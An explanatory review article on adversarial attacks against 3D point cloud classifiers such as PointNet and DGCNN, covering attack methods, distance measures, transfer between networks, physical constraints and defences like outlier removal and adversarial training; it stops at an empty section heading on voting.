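# Adversarial robustness of point cloud classifiers and the attribution methods used to analyse them

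## How a point cloud classifier works and what it means to fool one

A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a set of points in three-dimensional space and names the object whose surface they lie on, such as a chair or a guitar. An attacker can make the network answer wrongly by shifting, adding or removing some of the points, often while a person would still recognise the object. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still answers correctly after such changes. To analyse what a prediction depends on, researchers use attribution methods, which score each point's contribution. The total score may be concentrated in a few points or spread across many, and whether this difference is related to robustness is an open question.

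Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, trace the study of such attacks to a 2013 finding that slight changes to a picture could mislead an image classifier. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, extended the idea to networks that work directly on 3D points, and say they were the first to study attacks on these networks extensively. They attacked one such network, PointNet, partly because it had a reputation for tolerating noise and missing points.

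### Point clouds and the problem of order

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D points. Each point has three coordinates (x, y, z), and some datasets add colour or the direction the surface faces. Most 3D sensors produce point clouds as their raw output, including depth cameras and LiDAR scanners, which measure distance with laser light. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) lists indoor navigation, self-driving vehicles and robotics among the uses of point clouds. Research benchmarks often start instead from CAD models, which are digital designs of objects. The usual method comes from Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, who sampled 1,024 points uniformly from the surface of each model and rescaled them to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

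A computer file has to list the points in some order, but the order carries no information about the object. A classifier should therefore give the same answer for all 1,024! possible orderings of a 1,024-point cloud. The output of an ordinary fully connected network depends on the order. When Qi and colleagues fed the list of coordinates straight into one, it classified 24.2% of the test objects correctly. Sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%. Sorting does not solve the problem because no way of ranking points in several dimensions keeps neighbours together in general, so a tiny shift can move a point far along the list. A recurrent network, which takes in the points one after another, reached 78.5%.

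A symmetric function, meaning one whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs, worked better. Sums, averages and maxima are all symmetric. In the same comparison, averaging gave 83.8%, a weighted sum 83.0% and the maximum 87.1%.

### PointNet step by step

PointNet builds its answer in three steps.

1. A small network processes each point separately. It has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, and it uses the same weights for every point. Each point leaves it with 1,024 numbers, which are the point's features.
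2. Pooling merges the points. For each of the 1,024 features, the network keeps the largest value that any point has and discards the rest. However many points go in, one vector of 1,024 numbers comes out.
3. Final layers of 512 and 256 units turn that vector into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the answer.

If h stands for the shared network, K for the number of features and γ for the final layers, the classifier for a cloud S = {x₁, …, xₙ} is

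f(S) = γ( max{ h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) } )

where the maximum applies to each of the K features separately. The complete PointNet has two further parts, small networks that predict a matrix from the whole cloud and use it to bring the coordinates, and later the features, into a standard alignment. They raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%.

Suppose that a cloud has four points and that h gives each of them three features:

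| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | **0.8** |
| B | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pooled by maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Point A has the largest value for features 1 and 3, point B has the largest for feature 2, and points C and D have the largest for none. Deleting both C and D leaves the pooled vector at (0.9, 0.7, 0.8), and since the final layers receive only this vector, every category score stays exactly the same. Deleting B instead lowers feature 2 to 0.6, the value for C. With mean pooling, the vector would be (0.45, 0.45, 0.475), and deleting any one of the four points would change it.

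Adding a point changes the pooled features only if the point exceeds at least one of the current maxima. A new point with features (0.8, 0.7, 0.5) exceeds none of the three, so it has no effect. A new point with features (0.2, 1.5, 0.1) raises the second entry from 0.7 to 1.5. Under max-pooling, removing points can only lower the pooled features, and adding points can only raise them. Moving a point is equivalent to removing it and adding one elsewhere, so it can lower some features and raise others.

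### Critical points and the upper-bound shape

Qi and colleagues stated this as a theorem. For every cloud S there is a critical set C and an upper-bound shape N such that any cloud T with

C ⊆ T ⊆ N

gives the same pooled vector as S, and hence the same output. The critical set has at most K members.

The proof constructs C by choosing, for each of the K features, a point of S that attains the maximum. C therefore has at most K points, and any cloud that contains them reaches all the original maxima. The upper-bound shape N consists of every position in space whose features are no greater than the pooled vector in any of the K entries, so adding points from N cannot raise a maximum. In the toy case, C is {A, B}. Critical points, in this sense, are the points whose features pass through max-pooling to the rest of the network.

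The theorem limits the critical set to K points, but in the standard network K is 1,024, which is also the usual number of input points, so the theorem allows every point in a cloud to be critical. The evidence for a smaller set comes from experiments. Qi and colleagues drew the critical points of several objects and found that they trace a rough skeleton of the shape. When they deleted half of the points from the test objects, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points if the remaining points were evenly spread and by 3.8 if the deletion was random. The accuracy of VoxNet, a network that works on a grid of small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0% when half of its input points were missing.

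Results of this kind gave PointNet its reputation for robustness, but they concern points removed at random. The theorem no longer applies once an attacker alters a critical point. If A moves, the new cloud no longer contains C, and if the new position lies outside N, some feature also rises above its old maximum. The theorem also doesn't fully cover the alignment networks. Their matrices depend on the whole cloud through a separate max-pooling step, so the guarantee holds for the complete PointNet only if those matrices also stay the same. Tan and Kotthaus point out in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* that several more layers follow pooling, so a point that survives it may have little effect on the answer.

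### Networks that use neighbourhoods

PointNet computes each point's features independently of the others, so it misses local detail such as an edge or a curve. Later designs add information about each point's surroundings.

*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies small PointNets to overlapping patches of the cloud. Farthest point sampling picks the patch centres by repeatedly choosing the point farthest from those already chosen. Each patch contains the points within a fixed radius of its centre, and a small PointNet condenses the patch into one feature vector. The centres then form a new, smaller cloud, and the process repeats. PointNet++ reached 90.7% accuracy on the ModelNet40 benchmark from coordinates alone. A version that used patches of several sizes and randomly deleted points during training lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the test clouds shrank from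 1,024 points to 256. One with a single patch size and no random deletion failed on sparse clouds.

DGCNN (Dynamic Graph CNN) links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. For each link, it computes features from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour, then keeps the maximum of each feature over the point's links. Each later layer chooses neighbours again by feature similarity, so points on two legs of a table can become neighbours even if they are far apart. PointNet is the special case in which no point has any neighbours. Wang and colleagues measured 92.9% accuracy on ModelNet40. Their network still worked reasonably well with half of the points missing, but accuracy fell sharply below 512 points.

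PointMLP returns to simple layers. *KAN or MLP?* (2025) describes it as a network that works in stages. Each stage thins the cloud by farthest point sampling and groups neighbours around the remaining points. It then centres and rescales the features in each group, applies a learned scaling and shift, and passes the result through ordinary layers with shortcut connections. Tan and Kotthaus report that PointMLP reaches 94.5% accuracy on ModelNet40. *HyQuRP* (2026), a paper on a partly quantum network, still includes cut-down versions of PointMLP among its baselines.

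Point transformers borrow the attention mechanism of language models, in which each element collects information from others using weights that the network computes from their features. *PCT* (2020) treats the entire cloud as a sentence and each point as a word. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) restricted attention to the 16 nearest neighbours, gave each feature its own attention weight and added a learned encoding of the offset between two points. It reached 93.7% on ModelNet40. The network takes maxima over small neighbourhoods when it reduces the number of points, but its last pooling step is an average. *Point Transformer V2* (2022) shares each attention weight across a group of features.

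In all of these networks, a point's features depend on other points, so the critical-set theorem no longer applies directly to the input points. A point that contributes no maximum itself can still affect the features of a neighbour that does. Deleting the point can also change which centres farthest point sampling selects.

### The datasets

ModelNet40 covers 40 categories of object with 12,311 CAD models. Researchers train on 9,843 of them and test on the other 2,468. Its objects are complete and free of noise. ShapeNet is larger, with about 51,000 CAD models in 55 categories. Researchers have mostly used it for labelling the parts of objects, but some attack papers also test classifiers on it.

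ScanObjectNN contains 2,902 objects in 15 categories, which Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) extracted from scans of real indoor scenes in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*. Many objects are incomplete because something stood in front of them, and some versions of the dataset include bits of floor or neighbouring furniture. For the hardest version, they shifted the box around each object by up to half its size, rotated and rescaled the box, and kept the points that fell inside. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) reports 11,416 training clouds and 2,882 test clouds in that version.

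Uy and colleagues trained six networks on ModelNet40 and tested them on scanned objects from the 11 categories that the two datasets share, with the background removed. The best network, DGCNN, classified only 49.3% of the objects correctly. When trained on the scans themselves, DGCNN scored 86.2% on the cleanest version of the scanned dataset and 78.1% on the hardest, while PointNet scored 79.2% and 68.2%. An attack result from ModelNet40 alone therefore describes how a classifier behaves on unusually clean data.

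### Adversarial examples and attack success

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer, such as "bottle" for a chair. Xiang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Given a cloud x, a classifier F and a target category t, find the cloud x′ that minimises D(x, x′) subject to F(x′) = t, where D measures the size of the change. An untargeted attack only needs F(x′) to differ from the correct category, which is easier because any of the other 39 categories in ModelNet40 will do.

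Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to move each point to lower the correct category's score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit clouds and see the classifier's answers. Grey-box access covers the cases in between. An adversarial example made for one network may also fool another (transferability), so an attacker without the target's weights can make examples using a different network and try them on the target.

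The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test objects that an attack causes the classifier to misclassify. For a targeted attack, only misclassification as the attacker's chosen class counts. The success rate differs from the error rate under attack, which also includes objects the classifier already got wrong. If a network classifies 90% of clean objects correctly and an untargeted attack succeeds on 60% of those, the network still gets 36% of all test objects right, so its error rate is 64%.

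An attack's success rate means little without a perturbation budget, the limit on what the attack may change. With no limit, an attacker could replace a chair's point cloud with a bottle's, and the classifier would be correct to label it a bottle.

### Measuring the size of a change

The budget needs a measure of distance between two clouds. If points only move, each has a known counterpart, and one can add up the displacements or count the points that moved. This fails when an attack adds or removes points. Researchers then match each point to the nearest point of the other cloud. Write d(p, Q) for the distance from a point p to the nearest point of a cloud Q. For an original cloud P and a changed cloud Q,

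Chamfer(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P)

Hausdorff(P, Q) = max{ max d(p, Q), max d(q, P) }

where the sums and the inner maxima run over all p in P and all q in Q, and |P| is the number of points in P. Chamfer distance averages over the points, and Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case.

Suppose one point in a cloud of 1,024 points inside the unit sphere moves to a position 0.5 away from the nearest original point, and its closest neighbour at the old position was 0.05 away. The other 1,023 points match themselves and contribute nothing. The Chamfer distance is 0.5/1,024 + 0.05/1,024, or about 0.0005, while the Hausdorff distance is 0.5, more than 900 times as large.

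If all 1,024 points instead shift by 0.01, and each point's nearest match is still its own shifted copy, the Chamfer distance is 0.02 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.01. This jitter's Chamfer distance is 37 times that of the single stray point, but its Hausdorff distance is 50 times smaller. An attacker can therefore move one point far away under a tight Chamfer budget, or move every point slightly under a tight Hausdorff budget. A network that looks robust under one budget may do badly under the other.

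Definitions also vary between papers. The formulas above follow Tan and Kotthaus, who match points in both directions. Xiang and colleagues square the distances and measure only from the changed cloud to the original, which suits attacks that add points and leave the old ones in place. Naderi and Bajić describe the Hausdorff distance the same way in their text, but their formula measures from the original cloud to the changed one. For the stray point, their formula would give 0.0025, while Xiang and colleagues' version gives 0.25.

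## How attacks shift, add and remove points

The optimisation problem that Xiang and colleagues wrote down, finding the smallest change that produces the wrong answer, is difficult to solve directly, so attackers use easier forms of it. One is to fix a perturbation budget ε and raise the classifier's loss J as far as possible within it:

maximise J(x′) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The loss is the quantity that training makes small. It is low when the network gives the correct category a high probability, so raising it pushes the network towards an error. The alternative is to drop the fixed limit and charge for distance:

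minimise g(x′) + λ D(x, x′)

Here g measures how far the attack is from success, and λ sets how heavily moving points is penalised. The budget form gives a success rate for changes of a given size. The penalty form usually succeeds on almost every object, so the size of the changes it needed is more informative than its success rate.

### Gradient steps on coordinates

The fast gradient method, which comes from work on images, calculates how the loss changes with each input number and takes one step in the direction that raises it. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, applied it to coordinates in three ways. If ∇J is the gradient for the whole cloud and ∇ₚJ the part that belongs to point p, the steps are

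sign step: x′ = x + ε sign(∇J)

per-point step: p′ = p + ε ∇ₚJ / ‖∇ₚJ‖

whole-cloud step: x′ = x + ε ∇J / ‖∇J‖

Suppose a cloud has two points, A with gradient (3, 4, 0) and B with gradient (0, 0, 12). With ε = 0.05, the sign step moves A by (0.05, 0.05, 0) and B by (0, 0, 0.05). It uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it treats 3 and 4 the same, and a point can only move in a few fixed directions. The per-point step moves A by (0.03, 0.04, 0) and B by (0, 0, 0.05), a distance of 0.05 for both. The whole-cloud step with ε = 0.13 moves A by 0.05 and B by 0.12. Most of the movement in this version goes to points with steep gradients, and some of them become outliers.

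In PointNet, a point that supplies none of the pooled maxima has a gradient of zero, so it stays where it is. Liu and colleagues used a per-point step of 0.05 and got an average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared movements) of 1.2. Since 0.05 × √576 = 1.2, this suggests that roughly 576 of the 1,024 points moved.

A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the starting position, which soon becomes inaccurate as the points move. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent also enforces the perturbation budget after every step by returning the cloud to the nearest permitted position. If the limit is 0.05 per point and a point has moved 0.08 from its original position, the projection moves it straight back towards that position until it is 0.05 away.

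Attacks succeed much more often when they repeat the step. With a whole-cloud budget of 1 on ModelNet40, Liu and colleagues fooled PointNet on 58.8% of objects with one step and 90.1% with ten. For PointNet++ the figures were 36.5% and 96.4%, so it was more robust than PointNet to the one-step attack but less robust to the ten-step attack.

### The Carlini-Wagner form

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on image classifiers is the model for most penalty-based attacks on point clouds. It replaces the loss with a margin between the network's raw category scores. If Z_c is the score of the correct category,

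g(x′) = max{ Z_c(x′) − max Z_j(x′), −κ }

where the inner maximum runs over the wrong categories. If a chair scores 5.0 for "chair" and 3.5 for "stool", its best wrong category, the margin is 1.5. The attack lowers the margin until the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, g then stops falling and only the distance penalty remains, which pulls the points back towards their original positions. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the wrong category leads by κ.

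If λ is too high, the points barely move and the attack fails, and if it is too low, the change is larger than necessary. Attackers therefore tune λ separately for each object, typically raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure, and keep the smallest change that worked.

### Xiang and colleagues' attacks on PointNet

Xiang and colleagues used a targeted version of this form, with ten rounds of search for λ. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 categories and tried to make the classifier assign each object to each of the other nine categories, for a total of 2,250 attacks.

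Attacks that shifted existing points succeeded every time. The average L2 distance was 0.30 for a whole cloud that fits inside a ball of radius 1. If all 1,024 points moved equally, each would move less than 0.01. The hardest pair of categories required a distance of only 0.47.

Adding points is harder to set up because a new point could go anywhere in space. Xiang and colleagues began with copies of the critical points, which have no effect on PointNet until they move. They then optimised the positions of the copies and could discard any that had hardly moved. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average of 88 added points under a Hausdorff penalty and 51 under a Chamfer penalty. The Chamfer version left more obvious outliers, as expected from a measure that averages over points.

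Another attack adds a few compact shapes to the point cloud. It collects critical points from eight objects of the target category and finds where they are densely packed. At each of these places it puts either a ball-like cluster of 32 points or a miniature airplane of 64 points, then optimises the added object's shape and position.

| Number of shapes added | Success with clusters | Success with airplanes |
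|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 97.3% |

A single cluster had to be large, 0.54 across on average, while with three clusters the average width fell to 0.18.

Xiang and colleagues did not let the attacker remove points, because they wanted the cloud to keep covering the object's surface. Removal attacks are limited by the number of points the attacker can delete. *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which deleting a few points with high saliency scores caused errors.

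### Outliers and shape attacks

Early attacks often left stray points visibly away from the object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, attribute this to methods carried over directly from images. Changes to an image can be hidden in its colours, but a point cloud usually has only positions. Lou and colleagues also blame the optimisation, which gives each point its own displacement without firmly tying it to those of its neighbours. When an object is hard to misclassify, a few points can move far while the total penalty stays low.

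Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, deformed the object instead, so that the changed points still formed a connected surface. They tested three such attacks:

- Perturbation resampling takes a gradient step, estimates the surface that the moved points now describe, and spreads 500 of the points evenly over it again.
- Adversarial sticks moves 100 influential points outwards, connects each to the object by a straight line, and places other points along the lines.
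- Adversarial sinks uses 30 movable centres that drag nearby points along. The pull weakens smoothly with distance, so neighbours move together and the surface bends.

Against PointNet, resampling succeeded on 97.5% of objects, sticks on 93.8% and sinks on 99.9%. Against DGCNN the rates were 76.0%, 83.2% and 100%. Resampling had an L2 budget of 2. The other two attacks used a penalty and searched for λ, with a very loose cap on each coordinate (0.5 for sticks and 1 for sinks, in a ball of radius 1). Liu and colleagues showed the deformations in pictures but did not give average distances. The changes are plainly visible but hard to filter out. When a filter deleted isolated points before classification, sinks still fooled PointNet on 84.7% of objects, while the success rate of an ordinary iterative gradient attack fell from 99.1% to 56.9%.

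### Moves along the surface

An attacker can also avoid outliers by sliding points along the existing surface. In their first paper, Liu and colleagues projected every moved point back onto its original triangle in the CAD model. The change was barely visible, but the success rate on PointNet fell to 26.0%. In their later paper on shape attacks, they let points leave the surface by up to 0.05 and took 20 steps instead of 10, and the rate rose to 89.8%. Both versions need a triangle mesh, either from the original model or from an estimate of the surface.

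The Shape-Invariant attack works without a mesh. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, approximate the surface around each point by a flat tangent plane and repeat the following steps 50 times:

1. Find the direction in which the point's nearest neighbours vary least. This direction is perpendicular to the surface.
2. Rotate the coordinates so that the third axis points in this direction.
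3. Calculate the gradient in the new coordinates, set its third component to zero, and take a step of size 0.007.
4. Rotate back, and cut off any change of more than 0.16 in a coordinate.

A point with the rotated gradient (3, 4, 12) has a gradient of length 13, but the component in the tangent plane has length 5. Huang and colleagues call this second length the point's sensitivity, because it measures how fast the loss can change while the point stays on the surface.

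The Shape-Invariant attack fooled PointNet on 99.8% of ModelNet40 objects, with a Chamfer distance of 0.000215 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.0204. Huang and colleagues ran Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack without a target category, and it fooled PointNet on 99.9% of objects, with distances of 0.000325 and 0.0211. On DGCNN, both attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of objects, but the Shape-Invariant attack had about half the Hausdorff distance (0.0127 against 0.0246).

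The flat approximation fails at edges and corners, where the neighbours give a poor estimate of the surface direction and a step along the tangent can leave the object. It is also unclear how much the rotation contributes. *Eidos* (2024) reports that adding the same transformation to a different attack brought little benefit.

### Deformation where curvature varies

Lou and colleagues' HiT-ADV attack is based on the idea that people notice deformations more easily on smooth surfaces than on intricate ones. For each point, it measures how much the surface curvature varies among neighbouring points and adds a saliency score for the point's contribution to the correct classification. It uses farthest point sampling to divide the object into regions, and takes the centres of deformation from the regions with the highest combined scores.

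Each centre i has a displacement δᵢ. Every other point moves by a weighted average of these displacements,

p′ = p + Σ wᵢ δᵢ

where the weights add up to 1 and favour nearby centres. If a point gives equal weight to two centres that move by (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), it moves by (0.05, 0.05, 0). Points that lie close together have nearly the same weights and therefore nearly the same displacement, so no single point can break away. Further penalties keep the displacements small and allow sharper deformations where the surface is already complex.

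*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports that HiT-ADV, run with a budget of 0.55, had a 100% success rate against both PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet40. The attack changed curvature variation by 0.47 for PointNet and 0.19 for DGCNN, the lowest value for each classifier among the eleven attacks compared.

### Topology as an objective

Nampoothiry and colleagues' own attack, Topo-ADV (April 2026), is also meant to change the object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. It does this with persistent homology, which tracks these features as a ball grows around each point. On a mug, the balls first merge into one piece, then form a loop around the hole in the handle, and eventually fill the hole. Persistent homology records the radii at which each feature appears and disappears. A feature that lasts over a wide range of radii is probably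 part of the shape rather than an accident of sampling.

Topo-ADV turns these records into a vector that lets gradients flow back to the coordinates. Its objective combines a Carlini-Wagner margin, a topology term and penalties for changes in distance, surface direction, curvature and smoothness. The topology term first shortens the lifetimes of the main features and later lengthens them. After each step, the attack removes movement perpendicular to the surface and limits each point's displacement to 0.55.

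The attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN on all of them. It also fooled both networks on every object from the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. The spacing between points stayed very even, but curvature changed more than under HiT-ADV. On DGCNN, only one of the other ten attacks changed curvature more.

The experiments give little reason to think that topology is what fools the network. Against PointNet, the attack succeeded on 99.19% of objects with the margin term alone and on 99.09% with the margin and topology terms together. The topology term has a weight of only 0.001, against 10 for the margin and 5 for the geometric penalties. The published objective also appears to have a sign error. One part of the topology term is the squared distance between the original and changed topology vectors, and the attack minimises it, which would preserve the topology instead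 of altering it.

### Transfer between architectures

The success rates above all come from white-box attacks. Early adversarial clouds rarely worked on any network except the one they were made for. PointNet++ misclassified only 3.9% of Xiang and colleagues' shifted clouds, and DGCNN misclassified 1.9%. Even a second PointNet, trained from different random starting weights, misclassified just 5.5%, so the attack was evidently specific to one set of weights. Added clusters transferred better. The second PointNet misclassified 48.3% of clouds with three added clusters, and DGCNN misclassified 16.9%.

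Optimising adversarial examples further can make them transfer less well between models. Liu and colleagues tested one-step and iterative attacks on 16 distinctive categories. Among the examples that fooled PointNet, 30.6% of those from one-step attacks also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of those from iterative attacks.

However, different networks tend to be sensitive in the same places. Huang and colleagues ranked the points of each ModelNet40 cloud by sensitivity and compared the top 30% across four networks. On average, two networks shared 75.8% of these points, compared with 30% expected by chance. They then used one network's ranking in a black-box attack on another. The attack moves one point slightly at a time and keeps the change if the target network's score for the correct category falls. It fooled PointNet++ on 95.8% of objects after an average of 417 queries. With a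 ranking based on the effect of deleting points, it needed 988 queries and succeeded on 92.6%.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, suggest that attacks transfer poorly between networks when they can change every coordinate freely. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so such an attack can exploit peculiarities of a single network. Tang and colleagues expect better transfer from changes along a few directions that reflect how objects of a category differ, since every network has to learn something about those differences.

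The CoSA attack does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short vector (384 numbers here) and reconstructs the cloud from it. For each category, CoSA groups the vectors of known objects into five clusters and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. It then describes the object under attack as a combination of these prototypes, changes the prototypes along three shared directions, and reconstructs a cloud from the result. Finally, it limits the change in each coordinate to 0.18 or 0.45. The table shows the success rates on ModelNet40 with the 0.18 limit. PointMamba is a recent network that processes the points as a sequence.

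| Network used to make the attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 97.7% | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |
| DGCNN | 39.7% | 97.6% | 45.7% | 73.4% |
| PCT | 35.5% | 58.6% | 97.7% | 74.3% |
| PointMamba | 39.1% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 96.2% |

In the same tests, Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack on PointNet transferred to the other three networks at rates between 1.3% and 4.9%. Raising the limit from 0.18 to 0.45 increased CoSA's transfer rates from PointNet by only about three to five percentage points.

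Most of the gain in transfer comes from the prototypes. Without the prototypes or the shared directions, 27.4% of the attacks made on PointNet transferred to DGCNN. The shared directions alone raised this to 32.2%, the prototypes alone to 52.3%, and the two together to 55.1%. This supports the explanation's claim about the structure of object categories more than its claim about a small number of directions. Rebuilding an object from five prototypes also alters it before any attack begins, and the success rates do not separate errors caused by the rebuilding from those caused by the attack.

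Better transfer has a cost in visibility. The average Chamfer distance on PointNet was 0.00175 for CoSA and 0.00004 for the shifting attack.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The table sets out the main results for attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40 objects. L2 is the total displacement of the cloud.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Success rate | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
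| Shifted points, targeted | Penalty only | 100% | L2 0.30 |
| Shape-Invariant | 0.16 per coordinate | 99.8% | Chamfer 0.0002, Hausdorff 0.020 |
| HiT-ADV | 0.55 | 100% | Curvature variation 0.47 |
| Topo-ADV | 0.55 per point | 99.86% | Chamfer 0.0024, Hausdorff 0.23 |
| CoSA | 0.18 or 0.45 per coordinate | 97.7% or 100% | Chamfer 0.0017, Hausdorff 0.011 |

The limits in the second column restrict different things. A limit of 0.16 per coordinate allows all 1,024 points to move by up to 0.28 each (0.16 × √3), for a total L2 distance of up to 8.9. Liu and colleagues' budget of 1 for the whole cloud allows each point to move only about 0.03 if all points move equally, but it also allows a single point to move the full distance of 1 if the others stay still. An attack may therefore have a higher success rate simply because its limit was looser.

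Distances also depend on the scale of the objects. Xiang and colleagues fitted each object into a ball of radius 1, whereas Huang and colleagues used a unit cube. An object that spans the ball would shrink to half its size in a cube with sides of length 1, and all distances would shrink with it. The attacks also differ in whether they aim at a chosen category, how many steps they take and whether they search for the best λ. Liu and colleagues call it unfair to directly compare attacks that search for λ with those that do not.

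Published figures for the same attack show how much these choices matter. For Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack on PointNet, Huang and colleagues measured a Chamfer distance of 0.000325, while Tang and colleagues report 0.000041, about an eighth as large. The gap is wider for CFG, a transfer attack from 2025, for which Tang and colleagues report 0.0036 and Nampoothiry and colleagues report 0.32. Most of Topo-ADV's apparent advantage over CFG could therefore be a difference in measurement. A fair ranking needs the same trained network, scaling and distance formula, and preferably success rates at several budgets.

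### Physical limits on attackers

All of these attacks assume that someone can edit the coordinates after the scan. An attacker who has access only to the physical object has far less control. They can bend it, attach something to it, place other objects nearby or replace it with a 3D-printed copy, but they cannot choose which spots on its surface the sensor measures. This means they cannot move 1,024 points one by one. Huang and colleagues also mention LiDAR spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals to the sensor, as a possible way to attack a self-driving car.

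Lou and colleagues identify three kinds of change that help a digital attack but stop helping when the attacker builds the object. Outliers either distort the printed shape or drop out before printing. Rotations and shifts of the whole object lose their effect because the scanner may view it from another position. Moving points along the surface does not change the shape, so a new scan erases the movement. This particularly affects the Shape-Invariant attack, whose main digital advantage is that it keeps points on the surface.

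Large deformations are more likely to survive a scan. Liu and colleagues suggest shape attacks for physical objects and nearly invisible attacks for digital files, although they tested their attacks only on digital files. They also describe an earlier attack on a simulated LiDAR system that started with a plain box and produced large, noticeable deformations. Xiang and colleagues chose miniature airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around an object, but they did not say how to place scattered single points in the real world.

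Lou and colleagues adapted HiT-ADV to these conditions. Before each step, their method resamples the surface and applies the rotation, scaling and shift that most weaken the current attack, so the attack can improve only by changing the object's shape. They 3D-printed some of the resulting objects and scanned them, and the classifier still misclassified the scans.

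## Defences and how much robustness they provide

The success rates in the previous section come from attacks on unprotected classifiers. A defence can repair the cloud before classification, train the network to resist attacks, or replace a single prediction with a vote. Papers on defences usually report accuracy under attack, the share of all test objects that the defended classifier still gets right. This accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, can reduce it from above 80% to zero.

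### Removing points

Simple random sampling passes a random subset of the cloud to the classifier, for example 524 of 1,024 points. Classifiers tolerate random gaps fairly well, and an attack that depends on a few precisely placed points may lose some of them. The method cannot distinguish altered points from genuine ones, so it discards both at the same rate.

Statistical outlier removal looks for points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, give the rule. If dᵢ is the average distance from point i to its k nearest neighbours, the filter keeps the point only if

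dᵢ < μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. The usual settings are k = 2 and α = 1.1.

Suppose nine points have d = 0.05 and a tenth, stray point has d = 0.55. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the threshold is 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.15 = 0.265, and the filter removes only the stray point. If three stray points sit close together, each has two near neighbours, so the filter keeps all three. The filter also has little effect on attacks that slide points along the surface, and it cannot replace points that an attacker has deleted.

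### Restoring the surface

DUP-Net applies the same outlier filter and then passes the remaining points to an upsampling network, which produces a denser cloud of 2,048 points. The filter is meant to remove the altered points, and the upsampling network is meant to pull the rest back towards a natural shape.

IF-Defense estimates the object's surface with a network trained on clean shapes. It then moves the points to fit this surface and sends the adjusted cloud to the classifier. Diffusion defences such as PointDP first add random noise to the cloud, which masks small adversarial shifts. A network trained to reverse this process then removes the noise step by step. Ada3Diff, another diffusion defence, estimates how distorted the cloud is and uses the estimate to choose how much noise to add.

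These methods work best when the attack leaves most of the surface in place. DUP-Net's upsampling fills gaps between points but does not restore missing parts. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DUP-Net on clouds from which an attack had deleted 200 important points. DGCNN classified 69.6% of the objects correctly without the defence and 49.2% with it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes the classifier's weights. It solves two nested problems:

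minimise over θ the average of [ max J(x′, y; θ) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct category. For each batch of training objects, an attack first searches for the allowed change that raises the loss J the most. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered clouds. Training takes several times longer because every step includes an attack, but the trained network classifies new clouds as fast as before.

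Sun and colleagues trained PointNet in this way on ModelNet40, using seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and a limit of 0.05 per coordinate. The trained network classified 80.5% of clean objects correctly. Its accuracy under attack varied greatly with the attack, although the limit was always 0.05:

| Attack on the trained PointNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 72.8% |
| Iterative sign steps, 200 steps | 24.3% |
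| PGD from a random start, 200 steps | 16.1% |
| Three black-box attacks, 2,000 queries per object | 53.4% to 69.2% |

Testing the network with only the one-step attack would have overestimated its accuracy by a factor of more than four. Changing the pooling operation and training with 20 attack steps instead of seven raised accuracy under the 200-step PGD attack to 47.0%, the study's best result on ModelNet40.

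Adversarial training also protects mainly against the attacks used in training. Huang and colleagues trained PointNet on examples from an iterative gradient attack and tested it against AdvPC, an attack that uses an autoencoder to make its examples transfer between networks. The trained network classified only 4.9% of objects correctly under AdvPC, compared with 17.6% for the undefended PointNet.

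### Why voting gives a guarantee

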